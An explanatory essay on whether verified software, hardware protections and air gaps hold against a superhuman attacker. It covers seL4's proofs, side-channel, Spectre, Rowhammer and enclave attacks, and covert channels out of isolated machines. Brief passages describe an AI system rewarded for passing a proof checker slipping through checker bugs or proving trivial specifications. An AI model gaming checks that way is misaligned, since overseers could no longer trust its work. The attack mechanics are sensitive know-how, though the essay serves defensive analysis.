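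The kernel's specification states what every request from a program should do. It might treat the programs waiting for a message as a simple list, for example, whereas the C code stores them as records in memory that point to one another. The researchers defined when a state of the C program corresponds to a state of the specification, then proved that if the two correspond before a request, whatever the C code does next corresponds to something the specification allows. Because this holds for each request in turn, the kernel never does anything outside the specification. This rules out entire classes of common bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, because the specification contains no such behaviour.

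The original proof of seL4 stopped at the C code, as Klein (2009) explained, so users still had to trust the compiler that turned it into machine code. The usual compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably contains bugs. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a separate tool that proves that the machine code the compiler produced for seL4 behaves like the C code. The compiler itself doesn't have to be verified, because the proof fails if the compiler makes a mistake.

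Other theorems show that the specification itself isolates programs from one another. A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and what the holder may do with it. The integrity theorem guarantees that a program can't change data without authorization.

The confidentiality theorem compares two runs of the same system. Suppose the company's signing server runs twice with only the secret key changed, and its configuration allows no information to flow from the signing program to the file reader. The file reader then sees exactly the same thing in both runs, so it can't learn anything about the key. The theorem didn't cover timing when NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that developed seL4, presented it. It also applied only if devices couldn't write directly to memory and the kernel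 didn't pass on their interrupts, such as a network card's signal that new data has arrived. A networked server would normally need both direct memory writes and interrupts.

The original proof covered about 8,500 lines of C. It was 200,000 lines long and took 11 person-years. Heiser and his colleagues put the total at about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design and the research on new tools. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, partly because each type of processor needs its own proof.

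The table combines the list in seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, which added the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. RISC-V International has reported a machine-code proof for RISC-V, an open processor design, but the Foundation's list doesn't include it.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
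|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, running virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reported |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | No | No | No |

Each row applies only to particular boards and settings, and so far only to a kernel running on a single processor core. If the company installed seL4 on an ordinary Intel server, it would get a proof that the C code matches the specification but none of the security theorems. If it turned on the server's other cores, it would lose that proof.

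### What the proofs take for granted

The developers publish their assumptions in seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct, including the parts that manage the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel correctly.
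- No device overwrites the kernel's memory.
- For confidentiality, no information leaks through channels that the model leaves out. The developers know that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

The assumption about devices is easy to violate. Network cards and disks usually write to memory without going through the kernel, so an attacker who takes over a network card's driver could make the card overwrite the kernel. Many machines have a component that limits which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations takes it into account. The company would have to either verify the driver too or trust it.

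Users also have to trust the program that checked the proof. The seL4 team used Isabelle, a proof assistant designed so that only a small part of it has to be correct, and a separate small program can recheck its work. A bug in Isabelle could help an attacker only if the seL4 proof contained a false step that the bug let through. This is very unlikely in a proof written by people trying to get it right, but more likely in one written by an AI system rewarded for getting any proof past the checker.

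seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* claims that the verified code has had no functional defects in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This is the project's own account, but the code is public, so anybody who found a counterexample could demonstrate it. An attacker who wanted to use one would keep it secret.

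The crash bug the developers fixed in July was in cache management on 32-bit Arm. A program could keep an old capability for a page of memory after that page had become inaccessible, then ask the kernel to clear the page from the cache. The kernel tried to use the page and crashed. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rated the bug critical and confirmed that it affected verified configurations. Systems built with the project's standard toolkits were safe, because they don't give their components the capabilities the attack needs.

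The same release fixed a worse bug in an unverified Intel configuration. With this bug, a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together run their own code with the kernel's full privileges. Bugs in unverified configurations can also last a long time. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* describes a crash bug that had been present in every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0.

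AI is now also used to look for bugs in seL4. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues fixed in the next release, version 17.0.0, all of them in code outside the proofs. This is only modest evidence that the verified code has no bugs, because the audit concentrated on code that the proofs don't cover.

### The attack on the helicopter

HACMS, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, tested whether verified software would stop real attackers. Researchers developed the methods on a small quadcopter. Boeing then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, a red team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. The team had all the relevant documentation and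 source code.

At the start, the red team took over the systems remotely and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. The engineers then divided the software into separate compartments, with seL4 enforcing the boundaries. Some functions still ran on ordinary, unverified Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the kernel can confine.

The later tests let the red team start inside one of these compartments. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a project history by the group behind seL4, records that in 2015 the quadcopter carried an untrusted Linux system for the red team to attack. In the helicopter test, the attackers were given root access (full administrative control) and still could not affect flight safety, according to AcaWiki's *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation reports that the team had six weeks,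 and quotes Kathleen Fisher, who founded the programme: "They were not able to break out and disrupt the operation in any way". DARPA was confident enough to repeat the attack during a flight with two test pilots on board.

This was a good test because the attackers started with root access, so they skipped the stage at which most defences fail and tested the barrier directly. But six weeks of work by one human team is weak evidence of what a superhuman attacker could do. The proof is better evidence because it covers every sequence of requests, not just the ones the team tried. The exercise was most useful for checking what the proof couldn't, such as whether the engineers had set up the compartments correctly on a real helicopter.

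DARPA repeated the challenge in 2021 by inviting visitors to the hacking conference DEF CON to steal a drone, and nobody compromised the seL4-based system. Again, the attackers were human and had little time.

An attacker can also misuse a drone without breaking out of a compartment. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens drones built on the HACMS approach and points to security flaws in MAVLink, a common protocol for controlling drones. A kernel can stop the camera software from sending commands to the flight controller, but it can't determine whether the owner would want the drone to obey a command that arrives through the proper channel.

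### Where people found bugs in verified software

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for results that disagreed, which turned up more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. The tests found errors in CompCert, but in parts that the proof didn't cover, such as the code that first reads in a program. In every other compiler they tested, the researchers found bugs in the middle part, which does the optimizing. They found none in that part of CompCert, even after about six years of processor time.

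In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington studied three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent with one another. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the proven part to the network and the operating system. One system, for example, relied on the network never delivering a message twice, but sent messages by a method that can duplicate them. Three other bugs were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

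More recent failures follow the same pattern. In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a library of formally verified cryptographic code, could produce different ML-DSA keys from the same starting data on different machines. The cause was a mistake in a small piece of unverified code that stood in for a processor instruction. Both bugs in the Lean-verified compression program lean-zip were also outside its proof.

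These studies support the strong claim about verified code. Most of the bugs were at the boundary, where a verified component interacted with something that behaved differently from how it was modeled, so an attacker would look there instead. seL4's list of assumptions is short and public, which helps defenders as well as attackers. The seL4 team can review 340 lines of assembly code by hand or with AI, but nobody can review the millions of lines in Linux as thoroughly.

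### How much cheaper AI makes proofs

Before AI could help much, verified software cost roughly $200 to $400 per line, according to an estimate by Heiser and colleagues. At that price, a kernel of 10,000 lines would cost $2 million to $4 million, and Linux, which has around 40 million lines, would cost $8 billion to $16 billion.

Even that is too low, because the work grows faster than the program. Heiser reports that it increases with the square of the specification's size. If a specification of size n takes n^2 units of work, dividing it into k equal modules and verifying each separately would take k(n/k)^2 = n^2/k. Ten modules would need a tenth of the work. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would probably be longer in total than the original. His group is trying this modular approach with LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 from small components,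 most with fewer than 500 lines. He reports that automated tools can verify components like these in early trials, and he expects the group to finish verifying the system in 2027.

Language models are also getting better at writing the proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs that passed a checker. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the steps. The best success rate on a simpler task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

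Most of those programs were short. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tested a small language model on 660 theorems from seL4's proofs. The model proved about 52%, compared with 27% for earlier attempts. But people had already worked out which theorems the proof needed and in what order, which was a large part of the original job. The two companies' Lean proofs about 3-SAT suggest that the strongest models can now organize a long proof too, although a mathematical theorem is much easier to state than the behaviour of an operating system.

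These results are success rates, so they don't show how far the cost per line has fallen for a whole kernel. If the easier half of a project's theorems became free to prove, most of the cost would remain. But the cost of writing proofs seems likely to keep falling quickly, because a checker can reject wrong proofs automatically. A model can make thousands of failed attempts at little cost, and nobody has to read them.

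### When the specification is wrong

Suppose a programmer asks for a verified program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. An AI system that writes both the program and the proof may well find the empty-list solution first, because it is easier to prove.

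People can see what is missing from a specification this simple. Larger ones are harder to read, and Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations aren't written in formal terms. The seL4 team reduced the problem by proving integrity and confidentiality, whose short definitions are easier to check than the full specification. The developers also test the verified code. The tests shouldn't find places where the code departs from the specification, but they may reveal that the specification isn't what the developers intended.

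The theorems still depend on how somebody configures the system. If an engineer gives the file reader a capability for the memory that holds the signing key, seL4 will correctly let the file reader read the key. The seL4 project has a language for describing which components may access what. A verified program sets up the system to match that description on one version of 32-bit Arm, but no proof can show that the company wrote the right description.

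An experiment by Anthropic suggests that knowing what a program is supposed to do helps an AI find its bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux and Rust* (2026) describes a test on 21 old bugs from four open-source projects, each of which broke a rule the software was meant to follow. When Claude Mythos 5 wrote informal correctness proofs for the code, it found all 21 bugs if the researchers supplied the rule and 8 if it had to work the rule out from the code. When it reviewed the code in a more ordinary way, it found 20 with the rule and 11 without.

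The difference probably overstates the value of a specification, because the researchers gave the models the exact rule that each bug broke. A complete specification would contain many rules and wouldn't show which one to check. Some newer models had also memorized many of the older bugs in training. Even so, the results suggest that finding the right rule can be harder for a model than checking the code against it. Newer models are also getting better at finding the bugs without being given the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of them by reviewing the code, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

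A superhuman attacker could use the same ability on a verified system. Since the code matches the specification, the attacker would search the specification for something it permits that the owners would never have wanted, such as letting the signing server sign files for anybody. The company could prevent this by requiring two employees to approve every file and proving that the server never signs without both approvals, but someone would have to notice the missing rule before an attacker did.

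## Can an attacker get around a proof by going through the hardware?

Proofs about software, including seL4's, rely on assumptions about the hardware. Attackers have broken those assumptions by measuring what a chip leaks while it computes, by exploiting work that the processor does in advance and then discards, and by causing bits in memory to flip.

### Leaks from timing and power use

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed how to recover a whole key from small timing differences like those in the signing server. Suppose an attacker knows the first ten bits and wants the eleventh. It assumes the bit is a 1, simulates the server's calculation for a thousand messages it has sent, and works out which messages should have needed an unusually slow multiplication. If those messages took longer on average, the guess is right. The attacker then moves on to the next bit, so a 256-bit key takes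 about 256 tests rather than 2^256.

Three years later Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun did something similar with power use. A chip draws slightly more current for some values than for others. The attacker guesses one byte of an AES key, uses it to predict one bit of an intermediate result for each message, and sorts thousands of power recordings into two piles by that prediction. If the guess is right, the piles have different averages at the moment when the chip handles that bit. If it is wrong, the sorting is effectively random and the averages are about the same. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker needs to test at most 4,096 guesses.

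Neither attack finds a weakness in the cipher. Cryptographers assume that the attacker sees only messages and their encryptions, and here it sees more.

### Spectre and Meltdown

A processor can carry out hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. Instead of waiting, it predicts what the program will do next and starts on that work early. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. In January 2018 researchers announced two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploit traces of the discarded work.

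The Spectre attack can exploit a program that checks that a requested entry is within a list before reading it. If the check has succeeded many times, the processor predicts that it will succeed again and reads past the end of the list, where a secret is stored. If the program then uses the secret to choose which part of memory to read next, that part ends up in the cache. The processor soon discards the secret, but an attacker can work it out by testing which part of memory has become quicker to read. Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors, which could speculatively read the kernel's memory before enforcing the rule that forbids it.

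Both attacks break the assumption that discarded work has no effect. On an affected processor without a fix, the file reader could learn the signing key even if seL4 correctly denied it access.

Chipmakers added defences, and researchers have kept finding ways past them. One defence clears the processor's predictions before sensitive code runs. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* describes TONTOU, which tampers with the predictions again in the tens of nanoseconds after they are cleared and before they are used. The attacker has to run a program on the target but needs no equipment. On an older AMD processor, TONTOU read protected memory at about five bytes a second and obtained the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts. AMD helped fix it with a Linux patch. Intel planned no further defences because it thought real attacks depended on too many conditions.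 *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, September 2026) reports another variant, which targets the compilers inside web browsers and the operating system kernel.

### Rowhammer

Rowhammer works because memory cells store bits as small electric charges and sit so close together that heavy use of one row can flip bits in the next. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed this in 2014. A random flipped bit usually does nothing or crashes the machine, so attackers target the page tables, which record what memory each program may use. One changed bit there can give a program access to another program's memory, even if the kernel wrote the correct entry.

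Хакер's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, describes three Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory, on Nvidia graphics cards. The first such attack, in 2025, produced only eight bit flips. GDDRHammer averaged 129 per bank of memory, and GeForge produced 1,171 on one consumer card. Both let a user without special rights take over the machine, but only if its IOMMU, the component that limits which memory a device can reach, is off. Most machines leave it off by default for speed and compatibility.

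The third attack, GPUBreach, works even with the IOMMU on. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise*, it combines flipped bits with ordinary bugs in Nvidia's driver. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty.

Nvidia had advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs most isolated bit flips. This reduces performance by about 10%, according to Sims in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*. In September, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reported that an attack called GPUThor defeats error correction, and that Nvidia had no patch yet. None of these attacks requires physical access, but the attacker has to run a program on the card.

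### Attacks on trusted execution environments

If the company rents its signing server from a cloud provider, the provider controls the hypervisor, the program that runs many customers' virtual machines on one computer. A trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX and TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, is a processor region meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the protected memory and signs attestation reports, which let a customer check what software started inside. The company would send its signing key only after checking such a report.

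Several recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM, a $50 interposer for the older DDR4 memory, redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the newer DDR5 memory with second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of setup.

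TEE.fail exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. The same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, a weakness that the cryptographers' guessing game is designed to rule out. When a protected program makes a signature, it fills a table with intermediate values and later looks some of them up. An attacker who matches the encrypted lookups to the encrypted table learns parts of a secret number and eventually the signing key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that Intel machines use for attestation, and with it they could forge a report for any software on a computer with no protection. Intel's older design for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports a terabyte.

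The server designs also don't check that memory holds the latest data. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to build an interposer, a board that makes the memory discard chosen updates. The processor then keeps using old data that the attacker prepared. On Intel TDX, this let them read another customer's protected memory and forge the attestation of their own virtual machine. An attacker needs one brief visit to install the board and does the rest in software.

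Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both place physical attacks on the memory bus outside the companies' threat models. AMD planned no fix, and Intel told the researchers that no update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. The companies gave the same answer about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Schneier objected that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

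The chipmakers had said before these attacks that they relied on data centres for physical security, so they haven't changed their policy. But a customer who wants protection from a cloud provider may not realize that the chips aren't meant to stop physical attacks by the provider's technicians. This limit matters even more for some blockchain networks, which let anybody join with their own machine if its attestation is valid. After TEE.fail, several of them began checking that machines are in recognized data centres. AMD is also adding tamper-resistant hardware to some of its chips (Amir, November 2026).

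Other attacks need only software and fall within AMD's own threat model. When an AMD server starts, a security processor fills in a table of who owns each page of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains how malicious start-up firmware can stop those entries from reaching memory while the chip still reports success. *Mior* (2026) describes a separate flaw that lets an attacker redirect the entries to a device they control, which returns the expected values when the chip checks them. This attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). *SKYFALL* describes how to recover data that a protected machine leaves in the processor's cache.

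StackWarp corrupts the pointer that a program uses to keep track of its temporary data. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that an attacker can recover an RSA key from one faulty signature. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s how such an error can reveal a key. To save time, software often computes an RSA signature separately for each of the key's two secret primes. If an error affects only one of these computations, the signature is right for one prime and wrong for the other, and a simple calculation can then recover both primes.

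| Attack | Published | Access needed | Equipment | Chipmakers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Physical | $50 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Out of scope, no fix |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host | None | AMD updated its microcode |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host and its start-up firmware | None | AMD updated its firmware |
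| DDRop | September 2026 | One physical visit, and control of the host | $159 in parts | Out of scope |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the host and its start-up firmware | A device such as a graphics card | AMD updated its firmware |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the host | None | AMD updated its microcode |

### How much a leak can reveal

Defenders can sometimes calculate how many measurements an attacker needs. Suppose a chip's power use contains a signal of +1 when a secret bit is 0 and −1 when it is 1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the signal squared divided by the noise squared, is 1/100 = 0.01. Averaging N measurements reduces the noise to 10/√N, so the signal begins to stand out after about 100 measurements.

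Masking makes this harder by splitting the secret into random shares. With two shares, the chip picks a new random bit each time and stores it alongside a second bit, which is the secret flipped whenever the random bit is 1. Each share alone is random, so averaging its measurements reveals nothing about the secret. The attacker has to measure both shares and multiply the results. The signals multiply to +1 or −1 depending on the secret, but the noise in the product has a standard deviation of about 10 × 10 = 100, so the attacker needs about 100^2 = 10^4 measurements. A third share raises this to about 10^6. With d shares, the number grows roughly as (1/SNR)^d, ignoring constants.

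In 1999 Suresh Chari and colleagues at IBM proved that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, whatever analysis the attacker uses. This is one of the clearest limits on a superhuman attacker, because no analysis can recover information that the measurements don't contain. If the company's server uses three shares and makes 1,000 signatures a year, an attacker would have to watch it for about 1,000 years.

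The proof assumes that the shares leak independently, with separate noise. Real chips often violate this. If a processor stores one share in a register and then overwrites it with another, its power use depends on which bits change, so one measurement can reveal information about the two shares combined. The attacker no longer needs to combine two measurements, and the attack that took 1,000 years takes 10. Signals inside a chip can also arrive at slightly different times, so that a circuit briefly combines shares that the designer meant to keep apart. In 2005 Stefan Mangard and colleagues used this effect to extract keys from masked AES chips.

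An attacker can also use a better probe. If it raises the signal-to-noise ratio to 0.1, an attack on three shares needs only 10^3 measurements. The same secret may also appear at many points in one recording. Masking does set a real limit, but engineers have to measure the finished chip to find it.

### What the defences cost

Masking adds a lot of computation because the number of operations needed to multiply masked values grows roughly with the square of the number of shares. With three shares, a multiplication takes about nine times as many operations as it would without masking, and it also needs fresh random numbers.

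Constant-time code adds less overhead. The instructions it runs and the memory addresses it uses never depend on a secret. The signing program, for example, would perform the extra multiplication for every bit and discard the result when the bit is 0. If half the bits are 1s, a simple version does about a third more work. Programmers also have to check the compiled program. In 2024 Antoon Purnal found that a widely used compiler had turned a constant-time step in Kyber's reference code into one whose timing depended on the secret.

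The processor can also defeat the programmer's protections against leaks. Modern processors change speed according to how much power they use, and power use depends on the data they process. Researchers exploited this in 2022 to steal keys over a network from constant-time code for SIKE, a month before mathematicians broke the scheme. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Researchers Spot New Hertzbleed Flaw Affecting AMD and Intel CPUs* reports that the researchers expected no microcode fix, and that running the processor at a constant speed would usually stop the leak but slow most systems considerably. TEE.fail also took keys from constant-time code, because such code hides timing and addresses but not repeated values.

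The seL4 team's approach, called time protection, is to stop one program from affecting another's timing. In a 2019 design, the kernel gives each program its own part of the shared cache. When it switches between programs, it clears the state they have to share and waits until a fixed time has passed, so that a program can't learn anything from how long the switch takes. As a result, each program has less cache space, and every switch takes as long as the slowest one.

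Heiser and two colleagues argued that proving time protection wouldn't require knowing how long each operation takes, only which hardware state can affect that time. But a kernel can clear that state only if the processor provides a way to do so. The researchers found that some channels remained on ordinary processors, and they asked chipmakers to specify timing behavior more clearly. Open processor designs such as RISC-V make the problem easier to fix, because researchers can add the missing instruction for clearing state themselves.

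Physical separation removes most of the remaining sharing. If the signing server is a dedicated machine that runs nobody else's programs, an attacker on the network has nowhere to run the usual Spectre or Rowhammer program. But the company gives up the savings of a shared cloud and has to guard another machine. The timing of the server's replies can also still leak information, and even a computer disconnected from every network emits signals that somebody nearby might pick up. In 2018, researchers at Graz University of Technology carried out a Spectre attack entirely over a network, but it leaked only about 15 bits an hour. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 17 hours to leak, provided that the server's code contained the patterns the attack needs.

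### Why are these attacks so rare?

Many security engineers think researchers exaggerate the danger of Rowhammer. An attacker has to know the exact memory and software on the target, find a useful bit that will flip, and run a program undisturbed for minutes or days without crashing the machine. Criminals can usually get in by persuading someone to open a malicious file. Sims notes that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack outside research.

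Engineers can also build machines that don't meet these conditions. A controller that runs fixed code from read-only memory gives an attacker no way to start a program. Three separate computers that vote on every result are hard to attack by flipping bits, because the same error would have to appear in two of them at once. Such machines are more expensive and less capable, but a signing server doesn't need to do much.

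The sceptics are right about present attackers, but cheap expert labour would remove several of these obstacles. Much of the work in a hardware attack is mapping an undocumented chip and adapting a known method to a particular model. An AI system could do this for every common processor and practise on a machine identical to the target, where crashes wouldn't alert anyone. Low speed often gives little protection either. Digital Trends reports that a full TONTOU attempt took around 18 minutes. But once the attacker has found a 32-byte key, reading it at five bytes a second takes less than seven seconds.

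However much labour an attacker has, they still have to run a program on the machine or get somebody into the building. But ingenuity can sometimes replace a physical visit. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites the small chip where a memory module stores its size. The computer then uses addresses for memory that doesn't exist, and some of them lead to protected data. Earlier attacks of this kind required somebody to open the machine, but this one needs only a script and administrator rights.

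The lack of reported cases is also weak evidence, because reading a cache or watching a memory bus leaves little for investigators to find. Attackers prefer easier methods, but that may change if AI helps defenders fix ordinary software bugs. Hardware attacks would probably become common first in shared clouds and browsers, where strangers already run programs, and much later on dedicated machines. Attackers may also get to use a hardware flaw for longer than a software bug. Intel can't change the memory encryption in processors it has already sold, so a working attack on it could stay useful until customers replace those processors.

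## Does an air gap keep an attacker out?

An air gap would stop most of the remote attacks described so far, because they need a network connection to the target. To steal data from an isolated computer, an attacker has to get a program onto it and then get the data out. If the program needs instructions along the way, the attacker also has to send those in. An attacker can succeed at some of these tasks without the others, and may not need all of them, since a saboteur, for example, only has to get a program in.

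### How Stuxnet got in

Stuxnet was a program that damaged uranium centrifuges at an air-gapped plant in Iran. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and according to IT World Canada, the United States and Israel reportedly used it. It could spread on USB drives by exploiting a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so a user only had to open the drive's folder to run it. It then looked for the controllers that ran the centrifuges and changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings.

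Accounts differ on how it first got into the plant. The Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying* mentions evidence that somebody planted it on the equipment. Others think it infected contractors, who carried it in without knowing.

Stuxnet could do its damage without sending anything out or waiting for orders, because its developers had built a description of the plant's equipment into it. They must have known the plant in great detail beforehand. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) points out that they still revised the program several times.

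### Spying with USB drives

The security company ESET (2021) surveyed every publicly known set of tools for attacking air-gapped networks and counted 17 over 15 years. All 17 were for spying, attacked Windows, and used USB drives to move data across the gap. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows automatically running programs from a drive. ESET found no case of an attacker using radio, sound or any other hidden signal.

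About half of the tools could only send data out. They followed fixed instructions, such as copying certain kinds of file, and the attacker could not change those instructions.

A drive can also give an attacker two-way control. ESET later described GoldenJackal, a spy group that attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and a government organization in the European Union from 2022 to 2024. In the embassy attack, its method worked roughly like this:

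1. An employee plugs a drive into an infected computer that has internet access. The malware copies itself to the drive, probably disguised as one of the employee's folders.
2. The employee plugs the drive into the isolated computer and opens the false folder, which runs the malware. It saves a description of the computer to the drive.
3. When the drive returns to the first computer, the malware sends the description to the attackers' server. The server replies with more programs, which the malware hides on the drive.
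4. On the drive's next visit to the isolated computer, the malware there runs the new programs automatically.

ESET had to infer parts of this. It never saw the component that copied stolen files onto the drive, and it didn't find out how the group infected the first computer.

The survey probably missed some attacks, because security companies find new malware using data that isolated computers don't send them. Several of the 17 tools ran for years before anyone reported them. Spies may therefore have used hidden signals without anyone noticing, though they had little reason to while USB drives worked well.

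### Heat, sound, light and radio

A covert channel is a hidden path that a program already inside a system uses to send data out. For example, a program can run the processor hard to send a 1 and leave it idle to send a 0, and a nearby sensor can detect the change in temperature.

Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has built many of these channels. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) describes one of the latest, which sends data as ultrasound from a computer's speakers to an infected smartwatch. At 5 bits a second, the watch received data from a laptop without errors at up to nine metres. At 50 bits a second, one bit in eight was wrong at six metres.

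*TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a way to make a monitor's video cable emit signals in the format of LoRa, a long-range radio standard for sensors. The method works with the screen turned off. Many buildings already have LoRa receivers nearby, so an attacker might not need to bring one.

Two channels from October 2026 are much slower. Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026), in *SPECTER*, switched USB devices on and off, so that a phone plugged into the computer started and stopped charging. Noever (2026), in *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting*, varied a smart bulb's colour or brightness by amounts that are hard to see. The only message that got through the bulb channel was "hi", and attempts to send 8 and 17 bytes failed. The bulb channel would need better error correction to leak a 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes.

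The table shows the highest reported rates, many of them from comparisons in these papers. The last column is 256 bits divided by the rate, with no allowance for errors.

| Attack | Signal | Top rate (bits per second) | Distance | Receiver | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper | Processor heat | 8 per hour | 0.4 m | Another infected computer | 32 hours |
| Smart bulb (2026) | Visible light | 0.44 | At the lampshade | Camera | 10 minutes |
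| SPECTER (2026) | USB device state | 1 | Line of sight | Camera or observer | 4 minutes |
| MAGNETO | Magnetic field | 5 | Close to the computer | Phone | 51 seconds |
| SmartAttack (2025) | Ultrasound | 50 | Over 6 m | Infected smartwatch | 5 seconds |
| MOSQUITO | Ultrasound | 166 | 8 m | Speakers of another infected computer | 1.5 seconds |
| AirHopper | Radio from a video cable | 480 | 22 m | Phone with FM radio | 0.5 seconds |
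| PowerHammer | Current in the mains | 1,000 | On the power line | Current sensor | 0.26 seconds |
| LED-it-GO | Hard disk light | 4,000 | Line of sight | Camera or light sensor | 0.06 seconds |
| TEMPEST-LoRa (2025) | Radio from a video cable | 21,600 | 87.5 m | LoRa receiver | 0.01 seconds |
| BitJabber | Radio from memory chips | 300,000 | Under 3 m | Software-defined radio | Under 0.001 seconds |

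Attackers usually can't get a channel's highest data rate at its longest range. They also need a receiver close enough to pick up the signal and a program running on the isolated computer, which none of these channels helps them install.

A computer without malware leaks much less. According to *Injected and Leaked* (2026), accidental radio leakage is mainly a risk for strong digital signals, such as the picture sent to a monitor or keystrokes sent over a USB cable. An attacker outside the room might therefore read a password as an administrator types it, but would probably not pick up a cryptographic key that never leaves the server's memory.

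Fewer channels carry data into an air-gapped computer than out of one. Staat and colleagues showed that a program can use a device's own circuit board as a radio receiver, even if the device has no radio. The metal tracks on the board act as antennas, and a component that measures voltages records the signal. All 14 devices they tested, including eight cryptocurrency wallets, picked up radio signals. One board received 1,000 bits a second from 20 metres away. About 6% of the bits were wrong, which error-correcting codes can fix. But the transmitter used 20 watts, the boards had no cases, and the researchers had put their own program on each device. An attacker could use this method to send commands to malware already on a device, but not to install it.

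### How much can leave?

Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data reliably. For a common kind of noise, that rate is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the range of frequencies the channel uses, in hertz, and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio.

Suppose a program's radio signal covers 1,000 hertz and is as strong as the noise at the receiver. The channel can carry at most 1,000 × log₂(2) = 1,000 bits a second. If the attacker has to move the receiver ten times as far away, the signal may be a hundred times weaker, which would lower the maximum to about 14 bits a second. A better code can bring the attacker closer to the maximum but can't exceed it.

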